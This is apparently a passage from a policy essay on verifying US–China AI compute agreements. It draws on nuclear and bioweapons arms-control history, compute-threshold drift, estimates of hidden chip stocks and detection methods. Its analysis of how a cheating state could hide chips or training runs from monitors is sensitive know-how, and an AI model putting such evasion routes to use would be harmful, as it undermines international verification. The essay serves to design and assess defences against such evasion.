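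The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first safeguards system covered only research and experimental reactors. The agency gained broad powers to search for secret plants, under the Additional Protocol, only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. An AI inspectorate could also start small and learn from its failures, as long as none of them was decisive. Anyone who thinks a single hidden model could be decisive would want inspectors to have equivalent powers before the first violation.

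## Whether limits on quantity can contain an advantage in quality

Arms agreements usually limit numbers, because governments can count missiles or chips more easily than they can judge their quality. But a country can stay within the limits and still gain an advantage by improving what it has. In the New START example, more accurate missiles reduced the victim's retaliation far more than 100 hidden warheads did. Better training methods could similarly give a country an advantage under a limit on compute.

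### Huntington's two kinds of arms race

Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) distinguishes quantitative races, in which states add more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace their weapons with better kinds. France and Germany ran a mainly quantitative race before 1914, each enlarging its army when the other did. The naval race between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century was qualitative, as warships changed from sail to steam and then from wood to iron.

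A new kind of weapon can wipe out a lead in numbers. In the 1900s Britain introduced the Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns, which made older battleships nearly obsolete. By 1908 Britain had 63 of the older ships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only 12 Dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. A count of all battleships would have shown a British lead of more than two to one, even though its lead in Dreadnoughts was only four to three.

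Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war than qualitative ones. They take more and more money and men from civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. A country that is falling behind may also decide to attack while it still can. In a qualitative race, governments mostly move money from old weapons to new ones. British naval spending fell in the decade when ironclads replaced wooden warships.

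He also thought that qualitative races tend to keep rivals equal, because every new weapon starts the race again. He wrote of superiority in quality, "Once achieved it is always lost." He therefore favoured agreements that limit numbers and leave innovation unrestricted. On his view, it would be good if a compute threshold pushed the United States and China to compete over training methods.

Huntington gave two reasons why a lead in quality disappears. The first was that scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, which may well be true of AI. The second was that a country needed years to get a weapon from design to large-scale use, by which time the secret would have leaked and its rival would have started work. This applies much less to AI, because a developer can copy a finished model immediately.

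A temporary lead can also matter. France matched or surpassed Britain in ironclads from 1860 to 1865, and in May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction to Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with 19 to France's 13. Huntington quotes a military historian who thought the French lead might have been epoch-making if it had lasted longer or the two countries had gone to war.

### How nuclear treaties dealt with quality

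The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972 that limited launchers but not warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement held the United States to 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618, and capped launch tubes on submarines.

Both countries were then developing MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* notes that the United States had not added to its 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine missiles since 1967. But by the late 1970s, 550 of the land-based missiles carried three warheads each, and 496 of the submarine missiles carried about ten. The same 1,710 launchers could then hit about 7,300 targets, and an inspector who counted every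 launcher correctly would have found no violation.

MIRVs also made a surprise attack more attractive. Suppose an attacker fires 200 missiles at 1,054 silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. With one warhead per missile, the attack destroys about 140 silos. With ten, the attacker can target most of the silos with two warheads each and destroy about 940. The Pentagon's official history, from the OSD Historical Office, describes a similar threat from a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles in the 1970s.

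American leaders had a chance to seek a ban on MIRVs but were reluctant to give up a technology in which they led. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* says the talks began a year late, and that during that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years before the Soviet Union did. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, argues that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority but misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would catch up.

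Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) replies that he and the other main participants knew warhead numbers would soar. Kissinger later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could answer the Soviet build-up, and that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban.

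Huntington was right that the lead would not last, but equality did not make the two sides safer. Once both had MIRVs, both had reason to fear for their silos. A government that leads in training methods may be just as unwilling to let an AI agreement restrict those methods.

Other agreements did restrain quality by limiting what a country could test or deploy. The ABM Treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, later 100, and banned the testing of space-based defences. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which made it hard to develop reliable new warheads above that yield. Because nobody could predict a test's yield exactly, the two governments agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations.

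SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, tried to close the gap in SALT I. The treaty allowed each side no more than 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, according to EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties*. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them, so monitors could watch flight tests instead of looking inside each missile.

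Generals are reluctant to rely on untested weapons, and nuclear explosions and missile flights are hard to hide. An AI developer, by contrast, can try out a better training method on a small number of chips in an ordinary data centre, with nothing for a satellite or seismograph to detect.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapon but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme from about 1973, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He said they developed antibiotic-resistant anthrax and plague and prepared smallpox for use as a weapon.

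A count of equipment would have revealed little of this because, as Daley points out, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The convention still has no standing inspection system, partly for that reason and partly because governments could not agree on commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, but Western governments knew little about the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the expanded programme had been running for about 16 years.

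The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, so the Soviet Union had a very long lead. Yet the weapons are not known to have won Moscow any concession. It could not make threats with weapons it denied having, and a large attack would have risked nuclear retaliation.

The case partly supports both sides of the AI dispute. Monitors can miss an enormous programme for many years if it looks like ordinary industry, but even a long lead in a deadly weapon may bring little advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. A hidden AI model, however, could be useful to its owner without being used to threaten or attack anyone.

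### How far a compute threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the threshold allows 27 times as much effective training after three years. If it falls to a sixth each year, the threshold allows 216 times as much.

The threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues use comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch and elsewhere examined models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6 at the slow end of that range and about 150 at the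 fast end.

| Compute needed for the same result | Effective training a fixed threshold admits after three years | H100s that would then match a run on 24,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 6 times as much | about 4,000 |
| Falls to a third each year | 27 times as much | about 890 |
| Halves every 5 months | 147 times as much | about 160 |
| Falls to a sixth each year | 216 times as much | about 110 |

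The run in the last column is the four-month, 10^26 FLOP run used earlier to illustrate Daley's agreement.

More recent progress may have been faster. In December 2025, MIRI's Aaron Scher published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which he described as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he estimated that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold each year, depending on how he combined the data.

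If efficiency improved 16-fold each year, six H100s could do the work of 24,000 after three years, and any limit on chips would be almost useless. Such a rate seems unlikely to last that long. Developers can often match an existing model with little compute by training a smaller one on its answers, though this doesn't help them build a model better than any that exists. But a threshold meant to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach has to account for this kind of imitation.

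Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by training it further on a particular kind of task or giving it software tools. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques for Epoch in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They estimated that most of them improved results on relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have done, often for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. One such gain on top of 27 times as much effective training would make 135 times. (Scher's estimate already includes improvements of this kind, so nobody should add them to it again.)

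Scher and colleagues put the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an openly published OpenAI model, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times their proposed ceiling. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could match that model under the ceiling in about 18 months. If it improves sixfold, that could take about 11 months. Efficiency could improve even faster if AI systems took over more of the research.

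### Whether counting misses the point

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, reject this whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, so that countries compete in chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument, and that they edited it.)

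Some opponents of an AI agreement with China point out that the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to helping with a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory for an inspector to find. They expect China to cheat on any agreement while American law makes American companies comply. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible themselves.

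Their example is a good reason not to expect inspectors to police how people use a model. But a training threshold applies earlier, when a developer needs many chips for a long time. Their own policy also depends on tracking chips. They want controls to cover cloud services and hardware that companies have already sold, and they admit that enforcement has gaps today. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

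Supporters of thresholds can also reply that governments could lower them as methods improve. Scher and colleagues' draft allows for this, and a change would need approval from only a few countries. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to offset the improvement. Negotiators could write those reductions into the original agreement so that neither side could block them later.

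But they would have to guess the rate of progress. If they planned for threefold progress a year and the real rate was sixfold, after three years the lowered threshold would still allow eight times as much effective training as they intended. A country with a secret method would also know that the threshold was too high and have a strong incentive not to reveal it. And a lower threshold would bring many more companies and universities under monitoring.

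A limit on the total number of chips restricts training, later improvements and extra computation at the time of use all at once, because they all need chips. Counting in H100-equivalents also accounts for faster chips, much as the SALT II rule accounted for missiles with several warheads. It doesn't account for better software, but developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better software.

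Even an imperfect limit on quantity can slow progress a great deal. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, effective training compute would grow 12-fold a year, or 1,728-fold in three years. If compute were frozen, effective training compute would grow 27-fold in three years, still enough to make the original threshold a poor guide to what a model can do.

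### How small a violation monitors would have to catch

Suppose monitors are certain to find any hidden run of at least 10^25 FLOP and have no chance of finding a smaller one. An agreement meant to keep other countries from secretly building the kind of model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would start with a tenfold margin. At the threefold rate, that margin would disappear in about 25 months, because a run of just under 10^25 FLOP would then produce an equally capable model. At the sixfold rate, it would disappear in about 15 months.

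Monitors already catch all large runs, so raising the detection probability for those would not help. They would need evidence that reveals smaller runs. After three years at the threefold annual rate, the run they had to find would use about 890 H100s and 1.3 megawatts, down from 24,000 chips and 34 megawatts.

Smaller runs could also be hidden in many more places. In the earlier example, one of 500 large data centres hid a forbidden run, and a site that failed the monitors' test had about an 8 per cent chance of being the one hiding it. If 5,000 sites were large enough to hide the smaller run, the same test would flag about 100 innocent sites, and a flagged site would have less than a 1 per cent chance of hiding the run. Monitors would need a test that is both more sensitive and less likely to flag innocent sites.

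How much the target shrinks depends on what a government fears. A government worried about the AI itself has to allow for the full fall in training compute, because a model that is dangerous when it takes 10^26 FLOP to train is just as dangerous when it takes 1/27 as much.

A government that mainly fears falling behind a rival can allow for less algorithmic progress, provided the agreement lets it keep developing AI. It can use published improvements too, so only the rival's secret ones threaten it. Suppose it wants to guard against one secret advance as large as the transformer, which improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.2. Monitors would then have to catch training runs of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3,300 H100s running for four months, but this threshold would not have to fall every year.

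A country that complied with a halt like MIRI's would not be making such improvements, so the draft's restrictions on research should slow the drift among those who obey them. But to enforce these restrictions, monitors would have to detect a few researchers testing ideas on a modest number of chips, which is a much smaller operation than a training run.

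## How large a hidden AI programme could be, and how likely it is to be found

Better training methods let a party that cheats do more with each hidden chip, but it still has to hide some chips. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, gives the most detailed public estimate of how many in *AI 2040*, a scenario it released in July 2026. The group recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

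### The chips that Plan A would miss

Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the two countries or in states that depend on them. He adds that most existing chips are in giant data centres that use a whole power station's output, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could lead investigators to the rest. The group estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

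The scenario's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's effort and America's countermeasures are competent. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

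Washington might strongly suspect a diversion of that size without having the unambiguous proof it would need to persuade allies or end the agreement.

In one branch of the scenario, a smaller covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and uses about half of them for AI research. The covert project would have 0.25 per cent of all the chips, or about 0.5 per cent of the number used for legal AI research. The table compares this with the other estimates, and with the 10^26 FLOP training run used earlier to illustrate Daley's agreement. The table assumes that all the hidden chips could work together at the same efficiency.

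| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 15 days |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 days |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2 days |
| High end of the range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1 day |
| Everything outside the traced 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% | 1 day |

Even the low end would be more than enough to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Plan A tolerates a hidden stock of this size because it expects the project to advance slowly, whether or not monitors would find it.

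A small share of the world's chips can also be a large share of one country's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that were still true when the agreement began, a hidden stock of 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would equal more than a quarter of what those companies owned. The missing chips could all be in one country, so a worldwide figure doesn't establish Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under inspection.

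As described earlier, MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Epoch's figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million in early 2026, so MIRI's range is 0.05 to 2.5 per cent of the total. Plan A and MIRI roughly agree about the share that could go missing, but Plan A's absolute numbers are larger because it forecasts a much larger stock by 2029. If governments could trace 98.5 per cent at any time, an agreement covering 20 million would miss 300,000, and one covering 200 million would miss 3 million.

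### Sales and factory records

Sales records show how many chips exist and who first bought them. Outsiders can already make rough estimates. Epoch AI, for example, uses Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending to work out how many Nvidia chips each big American company has.

These methods are still too imprecise for Plan A. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a category for other owners. The error had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, which is more than three times the 1.5 per cent that Plan A would leave untraced. Two weeks later, Epoch added its estimates of the Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China.

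Governments could do much better than Epoch, because they could demand the invoices and serial numbers. But an invoice shows only what the buyer told the seller. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports that China's Huawei stockpiled chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, before export controls took effect. Huawei used shell companies to get dies from TSMC, so TSMC's records would have included those dies, but under the wrong customer's name.

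Resale and foreign subsidiaries make chips harder to track. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, describes a gap in American export rules that may have let Chinese companies buy restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad. It is unclear how many they got, though orders to Southeast Asia, where many of these subsidiaries are, had surged over the previous year. New guidance from the US Commerce Department let companies that had bought such chips without a licence keep using them until further notice, and did not require chipmakers to check where their orders ended up.

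A country could also make chips that never appear in a foreign company's records. Chinese scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype machine for making advanced chips in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. Former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company whose most advanced machines China cannot buy, built it by reverse engineering. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, yet the public learned of it only after it was complete, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier. A secret factory would also need many other machines and a steady supply of materials and parts.

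Ordinary computers and phones are a less plausible source of hidden compute. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from *AI 2040* that a single frontier model would need 5 to 10 per cent of all the computers and phones in the world. It also puts the largest training efforts spread across many separate machines at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Monitors can therefore concentrate on specialised chips for now, though better distributed training methods would change that.

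### Power, heat and satellite photographs

At the power consumption assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, as much as 580,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work with each watt. If they were three times as efficient, the same computing power would need about 240 megawatts. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

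A single site of that size would be hard to overlook, particularly while builders were connecting it to the grid, but a government could spread the project over several sites. Epoch AI, which maps American data centres from satellite images and public documents, says that it probably misses some obscure ones, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. Eight such sites could hold all 500,000 even without more efficient chips.

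Photographs also give only a rough measure of a data centre's size. Epoch estimates a site's capacity partly from the number and size of its cooling fans, and says the true cooling capacity could be twice its estimate or half, depending on how fast the fans run. A factory may use as much power as a data centre, so heavy electricity use is a reason to look closer but only weak evidence of a data centre. The inspected government also controls its grid records and could alter them.

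Satellites are the most mature of these tools and need nobody's permission, but a monitor that relied on them alone would have to find every suspicious building. Tracking chips from the factory gives the monitor a second way to find the same project. It would also still work if developers learned to train one model across many distant data centres, none of which would stand out. In a 2026 list of recommendations, the Institute for Progress urges American intelligence agencies to develop and deploy ways of monitoring AI compute without the other side's help, so it evidently doesn't think they have done this adequately yet.

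### Checks inside declared data centres

Once both sides know where a data centre is, they need to know what its chips are doing. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN scientific advisory board, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, either by controlling where hardware goes or by changing its design.

The simplest check is to count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the declaration and seal the racks. Inspectors could start this quickly because they would need little new equipment. The check would reveal missing chips, but not what the remaining ones had been used for.

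To check whether a data centre is doing only the work its operator declared, inspectors can repeat a random sample of the calculations on a separate machine they trust, then compare the results with a record of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. If the two differ, the operator did something other than what it declared. If 1 per cent of the data centre's work is undeclared, inspectors who repeat 300 randomly chosen pieces of work have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one undeclared piece, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

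The sample has to be truly random, and the record has to cover everything the chips did. Operators would also need to run their software so that the same calculation always gives exactly the same result, which could slow it down. The inspectors' machine would have access to the company's methods and perhaps its customers' private data, which the people designing these systems list as an unsolved problem.

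Chips could also report their own location. A chip that contains a secret digital key can sign a reply to a signal from a trusted computer, which measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that computer. This could show that a chip was still in a region without revealing its exact address, and no inspector would need to visit. But anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from somewhere else, and older chips without the feature could not reply.

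Daley's agreement depends on measuring the compute used in each training run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by MIRI, says that checking only these totals, or how compute is split between training and other uses, would probably not be enough. It proposes a general design for monitoring a data centre when governments don't trust each other, and asks for readers to look for flaws in the written design before anyone tests a working version by attacking it in a laboratory.

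Alexander thinks monitoring technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. He discloses that he has recommended grants for organisations working on it. IFP was still recommending in 2026 that government and industry build test facilities and a first fully verifiable data centre. One to two years may be enough for a prototype, but two rival governments would then have to try to break it themselves before they trusted it.

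All these methods apply only to declared chips. A sealed rack or a sampling machine in one building gives inspectors no information about another building they don't know exists.

### Staff, spies and whole laboratories

A hidden programme needs people to build and run it, and any of them might talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons why such a project might not stay secret. More people would know about a larger project, and a more dramatic discovery would give them a stronger motive to speak. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice the project. The developer might also need many customers using its latest model to keep improving it.

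The chance of a leak depends on how likely each employee is to reveal the project. If a project employs 1,000 people for four years, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that at least one does so is 98 per cent. If each person's yearly chance is one in ten thousand, the overall chance falls to 33 per cent.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how rarely insiders may expose a secret project. It had about 60,000 staff at its height, yet its scale stayed secret for some 16 years until Pasechnik defected. If it employed half that many on average, it had used about 480,000 person-years of labour by then. At a rate of one such defector per 480,000 person-years, a four-year project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure. One programme in a closed country is a poor basis for a general rate, and leading AI researchers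 today have more foreign contacts and their absence would be more noticeable if they stopped publishing. Even so, the Soviet case is a good reason not to assume that a large secret programme will be exposed.

AI may make technical spying less reliable and human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, expects AI to make technical spying cheap but fill the information environment with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, so human sources may become harder to meet.

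Agreements could make it easier for people to report violations. Scher and colleagues' draft offers whistleblowers asylum, and inspectors could interview researchers in private. Governments can do both without waiting for new hardware, although employees of an authoritarian state might reasonably doubt that anyone could protect their families.

Inspectors might also examine a laboratory as a whole. An August 2026 article in the online publication AI Frontiers argued for this approach. Inspectors who could see a laboratory's staff lists, budgets, experiments and internal discussions might notice that its best engineers had moved to an unexplained project, or that its researchers knew the results of experiments missing from its records. These clues don't depend on accurate data from chips. They might also reveal a better training method, which chip counts would miss.

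A commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan suggested something similar, in which Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn any extremely efficient method either country discovered, and each could secretly use it. Such inspections might make a covert project easier to find but also give it better methods. They would also expose far more than the narrow extracts of data in Daley's agreement, and each side would probably want to keep the other's inspectors out of its military laboratories.

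### How six layers add up

In July 2025 Baker and several co-authors described six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The group thought the six methods together could eventually let governments verify compliance, but many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined attack.

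Several moderately reliable layers of verification can together be very reliable. If six layers each have a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4^6, or about 99.6 per cent.

But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the cheat finds a single deception that defeats every layer. The total chance of detection then falls to 0.95 × 99.6, or about 94.6 per cent. Extra layers would hardly help, because even perfect ones could not raise it above 95 per cent.

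| Layers | Chance that each catches a violation | All layers independent | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 30% | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| 6 | 60% | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| 12 | 60% | more than 99.99% | 95.0% |

To keep the six layers' combined chance of detection above 99 per cent, the chance of a shared failure would have to stay below about 0.6 per cent. Near-certain detection therefore depends mostly on whether the layers are independent. They might not be if all the sensors sent their readings through one computer, or if the same company supplied both the chips and the devices that monitored them. Inspectors from each side could reduce that danger by bringing their own equipment, but the other side would then worry about what else it recorded.

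A more basic limit is that the six layers don't all apply to every violation. A monitoring device can catch forbidden work only on the chips to which inspectors have attached it. If the violation is an undeclared data centre, the two layers of devices don't apply, and the built-in features help only if the chips have them and the cheat hasn't disabled them. On the same assumptions, the three layers that rely on people give a combined chance of detection of at most 93.6 per cent. Chip records and satellites would add to that, but an undeclared site is still the violation that the fewest layers cover, and it is probably the one that most worries people who fear a decisive advantage.

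Extra layers also raise more false alarms. In the earlier example, one of 500 large data centres is guilty. Suppose each of six layers wrongly flags an innocent site 2 per cent of the time. If one alarm is enough to flag a site, inspectors will flag about 57 innocent ones. If two layers have to agree, inspectors will flag only about three, and the chance of catching the guilty site falls only from 99.6 to 96 per cent. Requiring two alarms is better for most purposes, but a government that insisted on a more than 99 per cent chance of detection would have to investigate every site with even one alarm, including the 57 innocent ones.

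### If the first declaration is wrong

Nuclear inspectors can rely on seals and cameras between visits only if their first count was right. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem on a much larger scale. If a country left chips out of its first declaration, inspectors could monitor the declared chips perfectly for years without learning about the rest.

Plan A would compare each country's declaration with the records of the factories and sellers. The two sets of figures should match, apart from chips that have since worn out. One critic in the discussion of the scenario believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half fail in that time, a worldwide stock of 200 million loses about 26 million a year. A country could try to hide 500,000 working chips by reporting them as broken, which would add only about 2 per cent to a year's worldwide losses, so inspectors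 would have to see the broken chips instead of accepting a reported figure.

Hidden chips would also wear out. At the same rate, 500,000 hidden chips in 2029 would fall to about 110,000 by 2040 unless the cheating party could replace them, which is why control of new chips matters so much. The critic could not recall the supplement addressing this.

The range in the supplement also depends on when the diversion begins. The supplement assumes that China starts a year before the agreement. Negotiations might take longer than that, and a government that expected them could start even earlier, before anyone was watching its purchases. But chips bought earlier would be slower than those available when the agreement took effect.

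The scenario responds to doubts about the missing chips by arguing that monitors do not have to find them all at the outset, because they can keep looking for the project afterwards. It considers a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents very likely to be discovered, though it is less sure of this than of its longer-term forecast. It expects that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and better ways of verifying AI work without exposing secrets will allow high confidence that no covert project exists. Nobody has built a lie detector that reliable, so this later confidence depends on an invention that would arrive late in the agreement's life.

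They don't attach a number to "very likely", and any number would mean little without a deadline. The critic quoted above, who wants a stricter plan that would dismantle the chip industry, thinks there is a more than 70 per cent chance that spies would uncover a covert project under that plan. If the chance were 70 per cent over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, and the annual chance were constant, spies would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the project in any one year and about a 20 per cent chance over the first two. That might be adequate against a project that needed a decade, but it would give little protection against one that needed two years.

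The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and remain substantially uncertain. It considers this one of the areas where more research could most improve the estimates.

The critic's stricter plan would destroy many existing chips, along with the chip factories and their equipment, so that a hidden stock could not be replenished. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little geopolitical advantage under Plan A, where everyone else would have far more, but might bring a considerable advantage in a world that had given up its chips.

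## How fast a hidden lead would grow or fade

A hidden stock of chips helps a cheater more if each AI advance speeds up the next, and less if rivals with far more chips also keep advancing. Plan A relies on the second effect outweighing the first.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that if AI began to improve itself fast enough, a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

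### When AI research would speed itself up

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest new ones. A better model makes this research more productive, and the research yields a still better model. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. But later improvements are usually harder to find, so the loop sustains itself only if each gain in capability raises research output by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

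Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quantify this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that raising the score by one point on a fixed number of chips takes methods about 15 per cent more efficient. Because research effort and the efficiency of methods have each roughly tripled every year, the researchers assume that research effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. A model that scores one point higher must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive, or the next point will take longer.

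They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If that whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent.

If each point requires 15 per cent more research effort than the last but adds 9 per cent to research output, each point takes about 5.5 per cent longer than the one before, and progress is 40 per cent slower after ten points. If each point added 20 per cent to output instead, the tenth would take about a third less time than the first.

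The 9 per cent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and if Claude only doubled their productivity, each point was worth about 4 per cent. But the 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have been worth 19 per cent, enough to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

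The threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that efficiency has grown exactly as fast as research effort. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, from three fields of AI research, that efficiency has grown 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. Using those ratios in Cunningham and colleagues' formula would lower the threshold to between 8 and 13 per cent. The low end of that range is slightly below the estimated 9 per cent, though the comparison is rough because the estimates come from different data.

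Chan and colleagues also calculate that once AI did all the research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed it. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

Thousands of copies of a model can generate ideas, but testing those ideas takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A company whose AI produced ten times as many ideas would have no more chips to test them on.

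How fast a hidden lead grows depends partly on how large experiments must be. If methods that improve a small model also improve a large one, a laboratory can test thousands of ideas with little computing power. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, every new generation of models needs bigger experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well additional researchers can make up for scarce chips, but their results were inconclusive.

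Better methods may also help little without large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better method raises a model's capability only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit it. In that case, a project with a fixed stock of chips would advance for a while and then stall, however good its ideas were.

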